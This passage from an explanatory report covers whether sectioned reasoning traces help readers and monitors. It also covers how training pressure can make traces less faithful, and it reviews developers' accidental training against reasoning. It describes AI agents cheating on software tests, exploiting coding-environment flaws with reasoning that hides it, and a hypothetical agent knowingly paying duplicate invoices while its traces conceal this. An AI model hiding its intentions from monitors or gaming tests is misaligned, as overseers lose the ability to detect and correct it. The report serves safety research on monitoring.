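| Agreement with listeners only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 94.7 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 94.1 |
| Mentioning hints only | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.39 | 0.67 | Not reported |

Training for correct answers alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points, and training for agreement with listeners raised it by 1.5. The changes are small and were measured by a single AI grader, but each was in the same direction on all four problem sets. REMUL kept most of the gain in faithfulness without losing accuracy.

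The last row shows the danger of training on a single test. The model became much more likely to mention hints, but both other measures showed that its answers depended less on its reasoning.

None of these gains came from sections. REMUL also reduced how often the model reversed course with phrases such as "wait", which probably made its traces easier to follow.

### Sectioned traces against plain ones

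Some claims about readability rest on very small tests. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026) describes models that summarise each step of their reasoning. Two annotators checked 20 summaries and found one that left out critical information, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. An AI judge rated another 1,000 samples, but neither check measured whether readers of the summaries understood more than readers of the full reasoning.

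Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, made a more direct comparison. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to write six tagged sections: their understanding of the problem, the facts, a plan, the detailed thinking, the answer and a self-assessment. For comparison, they trained matching models on the same amount of data to write only a think section and an answer. Three kinds of judge then compared the traces for readability:

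| Judge | Size of models | Sections better | Equal | Plain better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, three training runs | 1.7B | 70% to 77% | Not reported | 23% to 30% |
| Claude Opus | 1.7B | 32.1% | 39.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4B | 32.7% | 43.7% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus | 8B | 26.3% | 52.0% | 21.7% |
| People | 8B | 52.4% | 0.9% | 46.7% |

*ReFIne* reports a 44% improvement in interpretability, but its human readers were almost evenly split between sectioned and plain traces. Crowd workers compared traces for 80 problems, with three judgements planned for each problem. The published percentages fit 119 votes for sectioned traces, 106 for plain traces and 2 ties. If readers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 40% of the time.

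Readers called the sectioned trace clearly better about 60 times and the plain one clearly better about 23 times, though mild preferences leaned towards plain traces. Readers preferred sections in 62.5% of comparisons on AIME problems, which are hard competition mathematics, but in only 42.3% on the MATH-500 set. Sections may help more when a problem has many steps to keep track of, though each set had only about 20 problems.

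The AI judge QwQ-32B, which belongs to the same model family as the models under test, preferred sectioned reasoning far more often than Claude Opus or the human readers did. A developer who relied on QwQ-32B alone would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

Sections had a clearer effect on what the models disclosed. Sun and colleagues added to each prompt a line in which a professor gave the correct answer. When this hint turned a wrong answer into a right one, the models mentioned it 89% of the time with sections and 70% without, averaged across all model sizes and problem sets. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the facts section, where the model lists everything it was given.

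This is useful to a reader, but it isn't quite the same as faithfulness. A model that copies every line of the prompt into a facts section will include the hint whether or not it determined the answer. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper could see from such a list that the agent had received the note "sent again on request", but not how the agent used it.

Sun and colleagues also report that accuracy fell sharply when they corrupted the earlier sections. That is better evidence that the models used those sections, because it tests the effect of changing them.

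The self-assessment section is less reassuring. When the researchers replaced random words and numbers in the 8-billion-parameter model's traces, its average confidence on easy mathematics problems fell only from 9.80 to 9.67 out of 10. They take the drop as evidence that the model evaluates its reasoning, but an outside reader who saw a score of 9.67 would have little reason to suspect that the trace was partly garbled.

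The sectioned models were also less accurate than the plain ones in all nine comparisons on harder competition problems. On AIME 2025, the largest model scored 56.7% with sections and 68.3% without. The sectioned models had extra training rewards for tags, references between sections and confidence scores, so it isn't clear how much of any difference comes from the sections themselves.

### An experiment that would test error-finding

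Sun and colleagues asked readers which trace was easier to follow. There appears to be no published test of whether sections help people, or automated monitors, find mistakes. The invoice task would suit such a test. Each reader would get a file, a total and one of these versions of the agent's work, and would decide whether the total was right:

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No trace | How well readers do from the file alone |
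| Plain trace | Whether a trace helps |
| The same plain trace with section tags inserted | Whether layout helps when the wording stays the same |
| A trace the agent wrote in sections | Whether sections also change the content in a useful way |

Half of the totals would be wrong. To keep the comparison fair, a second model could insert the same mistake into every trace, much as Roytburg and colleagues did for their monitor test. The researchers would record how many wrong totals readers caught, how many correct ones they rejected and how long they took. The researchers could then repeat the test with a weak model as the reader. They should also record each trace's length, since longer traces helped the weaker models and Sun and colleagues' sectioned traces were generally shorter at the two larger sizes.

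If readers of plain traces caught 60% of the wrong totals, a study would need about 356 judgements of wrong totals per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. A study of that size is feasible, but considerably larger than the human study in *ReFIne*.

A similar design can test faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) repeats its measurements on a Qwen3 model after removing the instruction to write numbered steps with separate fields for the subgoal, reasoning and result.

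### Does training on form make the trace worse evidence?

Even if sections help readers, training a model to write them could make its traces less trustworthy. Monitoring is valuable when it works, as in OpenAI's tests on coding agents, where a monitor that saw the agent's reasoning, actions and outputs was very successful at catching attempts to cheat on software tests. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the opportunity to monitor reasoning "fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

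If training penalises a model whenever its trace reveals a bad intention, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the intention or by no longer writing it down. The reward is the same in both cases. According to Davies and Bearman, citing Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), penalties on specific content in a trace put pressure on models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

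Suppose an agent knowingly pays a duplicate invoice in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its trace shows this in 90 of them. Of the 910 traces that look clean, 10 (1.1%) come from runs with a duplicate payment. Now suppose that training on the traces reduces the number that show it from 90 to 30 without changing the payments. Then 70 of the 970 clean-looking traces (7.2%) come from runs with a duplicate payment, so a clean-looking trace is more than six times as likely to be misleading, even though fewer traces look suspicious.

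A reward for tags doesn't create this pressure directly. It gives the same score to any two traces with the same markers in the same places, whether or not one of them admits to paying twice. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) goes further and applies its format training only to the markers at the start and end of the reasoning:

```
loss = − log p(start | x) − log p(end | x, start, z)
```

Here x is the task and z is the reasoning. The loss has no term for the probability of the words in z, so it doesn't directly train the model to prefer some words over others there. A format reward under GRPO also affects the words between the markers, so it could accidentally discourage admissions if traces that contain them omit closing tags more often. Constrained decoding avoids this problem because it can enforce the markers without training.

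This defence is weaker when the reward depends on what a section contains. *ReFIne* gives a third of its reference reward for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the think section, so using all three earns the full amount whether or not the references fit the context. Sun and colleagues report that their models' references do fit.

Rewarding reflections for sounding confident or reporting no problems would be more worrying, because it would penalise the admissions a monitor needs. Emmons and colleagues advise against using even their legibility and coverage scores as training targets. REMUL shows that a reward based on the content of a trace can improve results on several tests of faithfulness at once. However, its tests used hints and reasoning puzzles, not an agent with misconduct to conceal, so they provide little evidence about whether such training is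 safe for monitoring.

Training pressure on a model's answers can also affect its reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) summarises work by Drori and colleagues (2025), according to which this can happen simply because the same model writes both. If training rewards answers that never express doubt, the model may also start to leave doubts out of its reasoning. The same paper adds that a reward that fails to capture what the developer wants can itself make reasoning traces harder to monitor.

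For scaffolds, this matters most when the phases are in the visible reply. A person or model grading that reply during training may also see the plan and the reflection. The developer then puts direct training pressure on those sections, even if the built-in reasoning trace is hidden from the grader.

Training rules that don't assess content may also affect how faithful a model's reasoning is. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment. One run used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting version. That model's reasoning didn't match what it did when it exploited the flaws, whereas the model trained without the penalty reasoned faithfully. The penalty may have discouraged the model from writing about cheating, because the starting model would rarely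 do so. Two runs are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that developers should test traces after any change to training, including changes meant to affect only the traces' form.

### What developers say about training on traces

OpenAI hedged its assurance that it put no significant direct pressure on GPT-6 Astra's traces, and keeping traces away from graders has proved difficult. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded reasoning during reinforcement learning. It showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood welcomed the disclosure and said OpenAI had changed the draft to address Redwood's most important criticisms.

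In a similar accident, Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. This was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind. Redwood Research says the exposure significantly reduces confidence that the model's traces would reveal an intention to misbehave. Nobody knows how much the traces changed, which makes them harder to rely on.

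Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind want more scrutiny of training practices to make sure those practices don't encourage opaque reasoning. They also propose requiring developers who move away from written reasoning to show that monitoring still works.

Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish, and found that all three report fully on how much reading the trace helps monitors detect harmful behaviour. The companies report only partly on outside access to traces and model design, readability, faithfulness, and how well monitors detect harmful behaviour. They use different tests, so their figures are hard to compare, although Google DeepMind reports readability in line with the 0 to 4 scale that Davies and Bearman recommend.

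Davies and Bearman left training pressure out of the five indicators because outsiders often can't verify it and companies are reluctant to reveal details of their training. They recommend giving qualified evaluators access to raw traces. Developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR for a pilot risk assessment.

A company can disclose that a model is harder to monitor and still release it. OpenAI released Astra despite reporting a substantial drop in monitorability. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it said the reasoning was still legible and informative.

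With a hosted model, a bookkeeper usually sees only a summary of the model's reasoning or the phases in the visible reply, and training on answers can shape those phases directly. If the model writes in its reflect section that the total is correct, the bookkeeper still has good reason to check it against invoices.txt.
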